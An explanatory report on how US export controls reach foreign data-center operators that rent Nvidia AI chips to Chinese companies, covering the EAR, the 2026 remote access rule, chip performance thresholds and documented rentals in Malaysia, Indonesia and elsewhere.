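# US export control jurisdiction over foreign cloud operators that host US chips

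## What are the rules, and who are the parties to a chip rental abroad?

The United States restricts who may receive its most advanced AI chips, and these restrictions apply abroad as well as at its border. A foreign company that buys such chips and rents out their computing power may therefore have duties under US law, even if it has no office, staff or servers in the United States. The extent of those duties is disputed, and the rules changed in November 2026.

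In a typical rental, a US company designs a chip, a foundry in Taiwan makes it, and a manufacturer builds it into a server. A company in Malaysia, the operator, buys the server and installs it in a data center. A company in China, the tenant, then pays for time on the chips and uses them over the internet, perhaps to train an AI model. The server stays in Malaysia. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a real case in which INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia.

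It is easier to tell whether US law covers a sale than whether it covers a rental. If the Chinese company had tried to buy the server instead of renting it, the seller would have needed a US licence, even for delivery to Malaysia. In May 2026, Tan could still call rentals of this kind perfectly legal. Since 19 November 2026, however, the remote access rule, officially BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has required a licence for chips bound for a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule's first deadline for operators is in February 2027.

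### The regulations, the agency and the statute

The restrictions are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The EAR cover commercial goods, "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, and some less sensitive military hardware. BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. A chip is an item, and so is the server around it, but an hour of computing time is not obviously one, which causes much of the trouble over rentals. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. A requirement based on the use is called an end-use control. The EAR also apply to reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and to in-country transfers, where the end user or end use changes inside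 one foreign country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the EAR, decides on licence applications and enforces the rules. The departments of State, Defense and Energy also vote on the committees that settle disagreements over licences. However, BIS (2026) said in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy, had directed and written the remote access rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". This could matter in practice because BIS staff will have to interpret the rule and decide on licences under it, although others drafted it.

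BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization act. *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, says the previous statute dated from 1979 and had been defunct for most of two decades. Presidents kept the EAR in force through executive orders and an emergency declaration that they renewed every year. ECRA replaced this with permanent authority. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) summarizes Section 1753 as authorizing the regulation of exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items subject to US jurisdiction. Section 1754 authorizes a list of controlled items, licence requirements, and any other action necessary to carry out the Act that other law does not prohibit.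 The argument over the remote access rule is partly about whether these powers cover a rental in which no hardware moves.

ECRA also frees BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and hear objections before putting it into force. Most of the chip controls have therefore arrived as "interim final rules", which bind companies before BIS has considered public comments. Businesses have complained about this. One commenter on the first chip rule, from October 2022, told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand it, and that even large foreign multinationals would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful trade to be safe. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS denied that the rules were so complex, though it did simplify some of them. It also defended the speed, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment that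 the rule was meant to keep from them. Foreign operators are now in much the same position. The remote access rule took effect on the day it was published, and BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, according to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The text could still change after that.

### Which chips the rules cover

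BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered entries on its Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. In 2023 BIS also added a paragraph ".z" to nine entries, to catch products that the list already controls for some other feature, such as encryption, and that also contain one of these chips. Many AI servers fall under one of these, 5A992.z. The usual name for the whole group is advanced computing items. (The remote access rule calls them "SI" items, for "Super Intelligence", because a recent executive order uses that term in place of AI.)

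What brings a chip into entry 3A090 is mostly its total processing performance, or TPP. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Neural networks consist largely of this operation. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, and 2 × MacTOPS is often the figure on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a raw count of operations would depend on which length the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying by the bit length largely corrects for this.

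A chip that can do 500 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 500 × 16, or 16,000. If the same chip does 1,000 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, the calculation also gives 16,000 (2 × 1,000 × 8).

In the version of entry 3A090 that BIS published in February 2025, paragraph "a" covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The chip in the example has more than three times that. The paragraph also covers chips with a TPP of only 1,600 if their "performance density", roughly TPP divided by the area of the chip, is at least 5.92. Otherwise a supplier could avoid the threshold by spreading the same computing power over more, smaller chips. Paragraph "b" covers a band of weaker chips. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. The entry covers graphics processors,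 Google-style tensor processors and custom-built chips alike.

TPP can also describe a whole data center. BIS instructs licence applicants to calculate the aggregate by adding up the TPP of each chip, according to the copy of the EAR that CustomsMobile hosts. The remote access rule's threshold is an aggregate of 12,000,000, or a little over 750 chips like the one in the example. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be far above it.

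### Who counts as Chinese, and what a seller has to know

The chip rules refer to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and rarely single out China by name. China, which includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, is in D:5. Macau is not, but the chip rules treat it the same way.

A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in China, even if the company's own address is elsewhere. Suppliers have therefore needed a licence since November 2023 to send advanced computing items to a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes guidance that BIS issued on 31 May 2026 to confirm this, apparently because some exporters had come to doubt it after the agency stopped enforcing a different set of rules in 2025. The test explains much of the appeal of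 renting. A Chinese company's own operator in Malaysia could not buy the chips without a licence. An independent Malaysian operator does not count as Chinese, so it could buy them on easier terms and then rent them to the Chinese company.

Many end-use controls, including the one in the remote access rule, apply only when the party shipping or transferring the item has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. BIS defines knowledge to include both positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer this awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog calls awareness of a high probability an equal alternative to actual knowledge, so a company gains little by showing that nobody told it about the forbidden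 use.

Suppose a dealer sells 1,000 servers to a new Malaysian operator and deliberately avoids asking who the tenants will be. The dealer has no positive knowledge of a Chinese tenant. But BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven warning signs, including a cloud provider that does not or cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, and a data center that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers. It also warns sellers not to "self-blind". A dealer who ignored these signs would find it hard to plead ignorance, and would have a much weaker case than one who asked, checked the answers and was deceived.

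The definition gives no number for a "high probability", so the threshold is less clear. In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), BIS proposed to replace the phrase with "more likely than not" and add a "reasonable person" standard. Both changes would probably have made knowledge easier to prove, but the old wording was still in the EAR in August 2026. It is therefore unclear whether a supplier has knowledge if it thinks an operator is only slightly more likely than not to rent to a Chinese company.

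### Three businesses that share a building

People use "cloud" and "data center" loosely for several kinds of business that US export law treats differently. The main difference between these businesses is who possesses the chips.

The operator in the Malaysian example rents out computing power, a business the industry calls infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The operator possesses the chips and keeps them running. The tenant decides what to run on them, within the limits of its contract, and can do so from anywhere with an internet connection. BIS's 2025 guidance makes the same distinction, referring to chips "already in the possession of" IaaS providers and calling the customers users.

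Co-location is closer to property letting. The owner of the building provides floor space, electricity and cooling, and the customer brings its own servers. The customer owns and controls those servers, and for most purposes possesses the chips. This makes a large legal difference. If a Chinese company places its own AI servers in a Malaysian co-location hall, somebody has supplied advanced computing items to a China-headquartered company, and supplying them has required a licence since 2023. If the same company rents identical servers from an operator in the next room, it has received no hardware. Many operators are themselves co-location customers, so a rental can involve a landlord who owns no chips, an operator who owns the chips but not the building, and a tenant who owns neither.

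Selling access to a finished AI model is further removed from the hardware. The customer sends a question or a document and gets back an answer, typically without learning which chips produced it, and can use those chips only to run that model. The company offering the model either possesses the chips or, very often, rents them from an operator that does. A Chinese developer may train a model on chips it rents from a Malaysian operator and then sell access to the model to customers in Brazil, in which case neither the developer nor its customers possess any chips.

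### Timeline of the rules

- 7 October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first chip rule, begins to take effect.
- 17 November 2023: The revised chip rule from BIS takes effect.
- 5 December 2024: BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) appears in the Federal Register.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
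- 13 May 2025: BIS issues its guidance on the diversion of advanced chips.
- 15 January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) appears in the Federal Register.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issues its guidance on China-headquartered companies located elsewhere.
- 19 November 2026: The remote access rule takes effect, and BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

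## How much US computing power do Chinese companies rent abroad, and why there?

Journalists have traced rentals of tens of thousands of advanced US chips to a few Chinese companies. The total is probably several times larger, but nobody has published a reliable figure. Most of the known deals are in Southeast Asia, where operators have been building data centers quickly.

### Why Malaysia?

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion in investment as a data center hub since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the country approved RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion) of data center and cloud investment across 86 projects, or 35.2% of all the investment it approved, as Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. These figures are for planned spending, so not all of the money has gone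 into buildings.

Mustaffa gives a figure of 117 data centers in Malaysia, with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. These are approved projects, some operating and others still under construction (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of the whole Asia-Pacific region outside China at only about 15,000 megawatts at the end of 2026, so a large part of Malaysia's 23,500 must still be unbuilt.

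The main hub is Johor, the southern Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore has the banks, network connections and regional headquarters, but little spare land or electricity, and Johor has more of both. *Malaysia’s Data Center Boom* also credits an investor-friendly government, and lists Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, among the companies spending billions there. Operators reserve electricity years ahead. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that they do this to lock in the price, and that the profit could outweigh the penalty for power they never use.

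Another reason Chinese companies rent in Malaysia is that an independent operator there could buy chips that they could not. TechSpot quotes a data center executive in Singapore who called renting offshore "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a structure that complied with the export rules. Tan points out that renting from a data center inside the United States was also legal, but thinks Chinese companies mostly avoided this because Washington can more easily collect intelligence at home. There are also ordinary commercial reasons to rent abroad. ByteDance, for example, rents some of its chips to serve its many users outside China.

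There does not seem to be an official figure for the Chinese share of demand. The same former manager suggested that operators may have reserved half of their future power for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen" under the new US rules. This is one anonymous person's guess, but it fits Tan's view that much of the region's new computing power will serve Chinese customers, who have reserved it in contracts of five to seven years. But US cloud companies are also investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and many Malaysian data centers run social media and online shops, which do not need the most advanced chips. Whatever the exact Chinese share, many of the contracts signed before November 2026 would still be running in 2030.

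### The rentals on record

The evidence for individual rentals ranges from company documents to a single accusation.

| Tenant | Operator and place | Chips | Value | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | About 36,000 B200 (planned) | Over $2.5 billion of hardware | Anonymous sources; Nvidia said it had no objection |
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,304 B200 | Nearly 75% of Nscale's 2025 sales | Press report; a company document names ByteDance's subsidiary as a customer |
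| Tencent | Datasection, Japan and Australia | A "significant portion" of 15,000 Blackwell chips | Over $1.2 billion in contracts | Anonymous sources; operator will not confirm or deny |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300 (planned) | Part of about $3 billion in Chinese leases | Anonymous sources |
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About $100 million of hardware | Press investigation |
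| Alibaba | Megaspeed, Malaysia and elsewhere | Unclear | Billions of dollars in deposits | Internal records and company registers |
| Unnamed Chinese company | Unnamed, Malaysia | Unknown | Unknown | Press report |
| Moonshot AI | Unnamed, Thailand | Unknown | Unknown | Accusation by a White House official |

The values are not comparable because some are the price the operator pays for the hardware and others are the rent the tenant has agreed to pay.

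ByteDance's deal with Aolani is the largest with a published chip count. The Wall Street Journal reported it in March 2026, citing people familiar with the matter, and Reuters said the plan covered about 500 of Nvidia's Blackwell systems. Each system holds 72 chips, for a total of about 36,000. Aolani was then running only about $100 million worth of hardware, so the deal would have made it some 25 times larger. According to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that it had no objection and described the deal as consistent with US export controls. Nvidia is the seller, so its opinion is not neutral, but Tan and most other commentators read the law the same way at the time.

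It is less clear whether Aolani carried out the whole plan. A company press release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* (2026), announced 22,000 more chips for Malaysia and the Philippines, which would bring Aolani's total to over 48,000. Without those chips, the total is a little over 26,000, which is 10,000 fewer than ByteDance alone was supposed to get. Either the plan shrank or the two counts cover different things. The press release mentions no Chinese tenant. It describes a "revenue-sharing and credit-support model" with Nvidia, so Nvidia may now have a stake in the success of Aolani's rentals. Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports letters of intent that would take Aolani from about 80 megawatts in Malaysia to as much as 580.

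INF Tech's rental is much smaller, but its supply chain is known in more detail. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker, which sold them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, according to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia chips travelled*. Indosat paid around $100 million for 32 racks after it secured INF Tech as a customer. The chips stayed in Jakarta and lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, although some coverage gave the impression that the chips had ended up in China.

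Aivres also supplied Aolani, and it sold Megaspeed some of its largest orders, so at least three of these rentals involved the same US supplier. Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Nvidia has since said it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

The Financial Times reported that one large customer had contracted for a significant portion of the 15,000 chips owned by Datasection, a Japanese company, and people familiar with the deal identified that customer as Tencent, according to Wccftech's *China Tencent Gains Access to NVIDIA Blackwell AI Chips*. Tencent's deal is often described as a rental of all 15,000 chips, and Tan gives that figure. The two companies dealt through a third party. Datasection's chief executive would neither confirm nor deny the matter, saying "I don't say yes; I don't say no", according to Asianet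 Newsable's *Nvidia Blackwell chips reach China’s Tencent via Japanese cloud service*. Datasection has also ordered servers with 10,000 B300 chips for Sydney. Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* describes the customer they will serve only as one of the world's largest cloud providers.

Nscale, a British operator, did not name ByteDance when it filed to list its shares in the United States, but a supporting document listed a significant customer in Singapore called Spring. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) identifies Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary that brought in 73% of Nscale's 2025 revenue. Nscale now has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese companies, though these are at different stages (EconoTimes, *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements*, 2026). Tencent's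 chips in Indonesia are still only planned.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home. AFP's account of that report, in Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025), does not name the company involved. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken the law. If the report is accurate, an operator or regulator who looked only at internet traffic could miss much of what a tenant was doing.

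The weakest evidence concerns Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. In July 2026, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, a senior White House official accused it of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* reports that the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. Obtaining the chips without a licence would have been a violation, but remotely using someone else's chips in Thailand was not in itself illegal at the time.

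### Alibaba and Megaspeed

Alibaba's dealings with Megaspeed are the best documented. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in Singapore in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, which would be smuggling rather than renting. The United States blacklisted the company in November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

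Several companies sit between Alibaba and the chips. The Next Web, citing documents that Bloomberg reviewed, reports that Alibaba ultimately owns a Cayman Islands entity that controls a shell company in Singapore, which deals with Megaspeed. The shell is apparently Apex Enterprise Solutions, which several reports identify as Alibaba's. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, buys the servers.

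*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) found that Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026. Apex therefore had more than an ordinary customer's interest in the hardware.

Reuters later reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth about US$13.3 billion in total. That figure overstates the business because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest items. In March 2025, Apex's refundable deposits came to US$2.12 billion for 615 systems and US$1.52 billion for another 440, or roughly US$3.5 million per system. A few months later, Speedmatrix ordered 249 of Nvidia's GB300 systems from Aivres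 at about US$3.2 million each, plus about US$0.5 million each for additional components. The deposit per system was therefore about as large as the price of a machine. Culper Research, which had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price, alleged that Alibaba had financed Megaspeed's purchases, and the size of the deposits fits that allegation.

Some of the other numbers also match. One US$1.1 billion agreement in Apex's section of the records adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second). Nvidia rates a 72-chip GB300 system at about 180 petaflops for 16-bit numbers, and 44,820 is exactly 249 times that. Another Apex agreement covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix ordered exactly 2,248 servers with H200 chips. Megaspeed probably bought these machines specifically for Alibaba.

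The Megaspeed records do not show who used the computing power or whether anyone in China used it remotely, and they contain no sign that hardware reached China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Reuters could not establish which orders Megaspeed fulfilled. Alibaba did not comment on the records but has said that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

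### Are these rentals large enough to train a leading model?

Tan argues that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune (adjust) an existing frontier model, but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair for the largest models of 2026, but it does not make a cluster of this size harmless. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training V3, a strong model for 2024, on 2,048 chips of an older and weaker type.

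A training run on the scale of Grok 4, a leading US model from 2025, would need very roughly 50,000 Blackwell chips for a few months. ByteDance could do this with 36,000 over a somewhat longer period. Apex's two big deposits would cover about 76,000 chips, if the systems hold 72 chips each and the two entries do not overlap. The newest models probably need more than this, and companies also need chips to serve their users. But Tan infers from the evidence that Alibaba and ByteDance have relied mainly on chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models.

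Chinese companies can also import some Nvidia chips legally. By August 2026, ByteDance and Tencent had each received a first shipment of about 10,000 H200 chips, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). The planned Aolani cluster would have roughly eight times the computing power of ByteDance's shipment.

### What is the total?

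*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one of Nvidia's older H100 chips, and a B200 counts as a little more than two. The range is wide because cloud providers with US headquarters hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022 and do not publish how much of this they rent to Chinese customers.

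The upper end looks much too high. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.7 million H100-equivalents in total, including domestic chips, smuggled chips and an allowance for Western clouds. A colleague at ChinaTalk made a separate estimate based on demand for AI services and got 2.8 million, but warned that both estimates could contain errors that happen to cancel out.

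Even the lowest estimate of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad is about equal to the estimated amount smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The rentals in the table with a chip count come to at most about 62,000 chips, or roughly 140,000 H100-equivalents. Apex's 76,000 chips would raise this to a little over 300,000 H100-equivalents, still less than half of the lowest estimate for the total. Either that estimate is too high or most of the renting has never been in the news. The second seems more likely, because much of the market belongs to large cloud companies that rarely name their customers. BIS may not know the total either. Its enforcement staff did not begin listing the countries where Chinese companies use Nvidia chips remotely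 until a few days after the accusation against Moonshot.

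## How does US law follow a chip after it has left the United States?

US export law reaches a data center in Johor, Malaysia, through the hardware inside it. If the servers are subject to the EAR, US law regulates shipping them to another country or passing them to a new user in the same country, whoever does it. This includes a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners, although BIS does not regulate that company's business in general.

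A server can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for its whole working life without anyone needing a licence for it. In *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (part 734 of the EAR), the Bureau of Industry and Security warns readers not to confuse being subject to the EAR with needing a licence. An operator therefore has to work out whether the regulations cover its servers, and then whether what it wants to do with them requires a licence.

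### What makes a chip subject to the EAR?

Section 734.3 gives five routes by which an item can come under the EAR:

- It is in the United States, even if it is only passing through.
- It is of US origin, "wherever located".
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of controlled US parts or software.
- It is the "direct product" of certain technology or software.
- It comes from a foreign plant that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or that depends on equipment that is.

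Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but a foundry in Taiwan makes them, so they are foreign-produced items under the EAR. People often loosely call them US-origin. A finished chip may go from Taiwan to Malaysia without ever entering the United States.

Such a chip comes under US law through the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule, in section 734.9(h). The chip, or the computer containing it, must be one of the advanced computing items. It must also be connected to the United States in one of two ways. It may be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as controlled software for designing chips. Alternatively, it may come from a foreign plant where some essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is the direct product of listed US technology or software. One such machine is enough, and the leading foundries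 use many, so it would be very hard to make a modern AI chip that fell outside the rule.

The rule also has a destination condition, but it no longer excludes anything, because it covers chips bound for "any location worldwide". The October 2023 version targeted a list of higher-risk countries that did not include Malaysia or Singapore. A Taiwanese chip that an independent Malaysian operator bought in 2024 may therefore have been outside the EAR, unless one of the other routes applied. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced the worldwide scope. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS has since rescinded most of that rule but kept the worldwide scope.

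An operator in Johor cannot tell from a server which machines a foundry used to make its chips. BIS has published a model certificate that suppliers can use to state that an item would be subject to the EAR under a direct product rule. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not regard it as the only check a buyer should make. For the best-known AI chips, an operator would do better to assume that the EAR apply.

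### The de minimis rule

The route for foreign-made goods with US parts has an exemption for small amounts, known as the de minimis rule. The calculation is:

US share = value of controlled US-origin content ÷ total value of the foreign-made item

If the share is 25% or less, this route does not bring the item under the EAR for most destinations. For the few countries under the strictest US embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10%. A $400,000 machine with $80,000 of controlled US parts has a US share of 20%, so this route would apply if a company in Malaysia sent it to Iran, but not if the company sent it to most other countries. The 25% limit applies to China, even though the chip controls target it.

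The de minimis exemption does little to free AI servers from US jurisdiction. Section 734.3 lists separate grounds for jurisdiction, and showing that a server's US parts make up less than 25% of its value rules out only one of them. The foreign direct product rule can still cover the server or the chips inside it. For certain destinations, some powerful computers that contain controlled US chips have no de minimis allowance at all. According to Morrison Foerster, companies also cannot rely on the exemption for a shipment that falls under the new control in the remote access rule.

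### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

Once an item is subject to the EAR, exporting it (section 734.13), reexporting it (section 734.14) or transferring it within a foreign country (section 734.16) can require a licence.

An export is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner. A reexport is a similar shipment or transmission between two foreign countries, if the EAR cover the item. An in-country transfer happens when an item stays in one foreign country but its end user or end use changes, so the server does not have to move.

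Under the EAR, a stopover does not change a shipment's destination. If a company in Taiwan sends a server to Malaysia through Singapore, the shipment is a reexport to Malaysia. Otherwise a seller could name whichever country on the route had the loosest restrictions as the destination.

For hardware, the definitions depend on where the item goes, who uses it and what for. They mention ownership only for spacecraft, where transferring ownership or control to a foreigner can itself be an export or reexport. For example, if a bank buys an operator's servers and leases them straight back, the owner changes, but the end user and end use arguably do not.

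The definitions of reexport and in-country transfer also do not mention the shipper's nationality. When BIS limits a control to Americans, it says so in the text, as in section 734.5, which covers certain activities of "U.S. persons" connected with nuclear weapons, missiles and military intelligence. A Malaysian company that sends a server to Indonesia is therefore the reexporter and is responsible for any licence, even if everyone involved is Malaysian.

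The shipment's legality in Malaysia is also no defence under US law. Under section 734.12, complying with foreign law does not excuse a breach of the EAR, and an EAR licence does not excuse a breach of foreign law. Malaysia may not accept this arrangement.

The definitions leave a large gap, though. An operator can run a server for years without exporting, reexporting or transferring anything, as long as the server's location, user and use stay the same.

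Software keys, the codes that let a customer use a product or renew the right to use it, are a partial exception. Since December 2024, section 734.19 has put a key under the same controls as the software or hardware it unlocks. For example, if BIS added a data center's owner to the Entity List after the servers had arrived, the original delivery would still have been lawful, but a supplier would need a licence to send a new key. This gives the United States some control over servers that never move, at least where they depend on keys that expire.

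### The two tests for a licence before November 2026

Before the remote access rule, whether a company needed a licence to supply an advanced computing item depended mostly on which country the item was going to and where the recipient was headquartered.

The October 2023 chip rule widened the destination test. BIS required a licence for destinations in country groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) and D:5 (arms embargoes), unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. The A groups contain allies and other closer partners. Israel, which is in both a D group and one of these A groups, was therefore exempt.

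This test required licences for all six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) and for Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, but not for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. An operator in Dubai therefore needed a licence before its first server arrived, while a similar operator in Johor could order without one. This was probably one reason why so much of the rental business developed in Malaysia. The difference was limited, because BIS said in 2023 that it would presume in favor of approving applications for countries outside D:5 and Macau, but applicants still had to wait for an answer, and BIS could refuse.

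The headquarters test stopped Chinese companies from getting around the destination test by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. Section 744.23(a)(3) applied this test worldwide, but only if the supplier had "knowledge" that the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS did not extend the presumption of approval to these companies.

A sale needed no licence only if it passed both the destination test and the headquarters test. A sale to an independent Malaysian operator passed both. A sale to ByteDance's subsidiary in Malaysia passed the destination test but failed the headquarters test, and a sale to an Emirati company failed the destination test regardless of who owned the company.

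### Did the headquarters test lapse in 2025?

The headquarters test became uncertain because BIS moved it in a rule that it later said it would not enforce. That rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required a licence to send the most powerful chips, those in paragraph "a" of entry 3A090, to any country. This made a separate headquarters test for those chips redundant, so BIS removed it from section 744.23 and folded it into the worldwide requirement in section 742.6. BIS left the test for the weaker chips in paragraph "b" where it was.

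In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and meanwhile not enforce it, but it did not change the text of the regulations. Greenberg Traurig notes that, without a formal rescission, companies risked breaking the law by accident. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes "uncertainty in the trade community" about whether the older headquarters test had been suspended too. Read literally, the announcement did suspend it, so a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore could buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence but would still need one for the weaker chips. BIS cannot have intended this result.

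Chinese companies reportedly took advantage of this gap. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which a source in the chip supply chain estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through it. Blackwell chips were among them. Asia Times (2026) describes Chinese companies rushing to fill data centers in Singapore and Malaysia with Nvidia hardware. An anonymous paper circulating in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened".

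Even 200,000 of these chips, if all were Blackwells, would come to a little over 400,000 H100-equivalents, more than all the rentals with a published chip count combined. But the figure seems to rest on one anonymous source. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* mentions Alibaba as a company that could have bought chips this way, but that does not show that it did. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) suggests the gap could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but independent operators were also buying heavily at the time, so the rise is weak evidence about subsidiaries' purchases.

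Some of the rentals also suggest that buying Blackwell chips through a subsidiary was not as easy as some of the coverage implies. ByteDance was still planning its big Blackwell rental from Aolani in March 2026, when the gap had supposedly been open for ten months. A company that could freely buy the chips through its own subsidiary might still prefer to rent, for instance to avoid paying for the hardware up front.

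### The guidance of 31 May 2026

In the one-page *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed, in response to companies' questions, that it was still enforcing the 2023 license requirement for the most powerful chips. Its promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule covered only sales to companies without a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

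The official view is that the guidance restated existing law. A BIS spokesperson told reporters that the requirements had been in place since 2023. A rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, before the guidance, gives this view some support. It kept a presumption of denial for exports to companies with a Chinese parent, including those located outside China. It would be strange to keep a policy for judging applications that nobody had to make, although some applications could have been for the weaker chips. Nvidia also told Reuters that the guidance did not affect it because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter.

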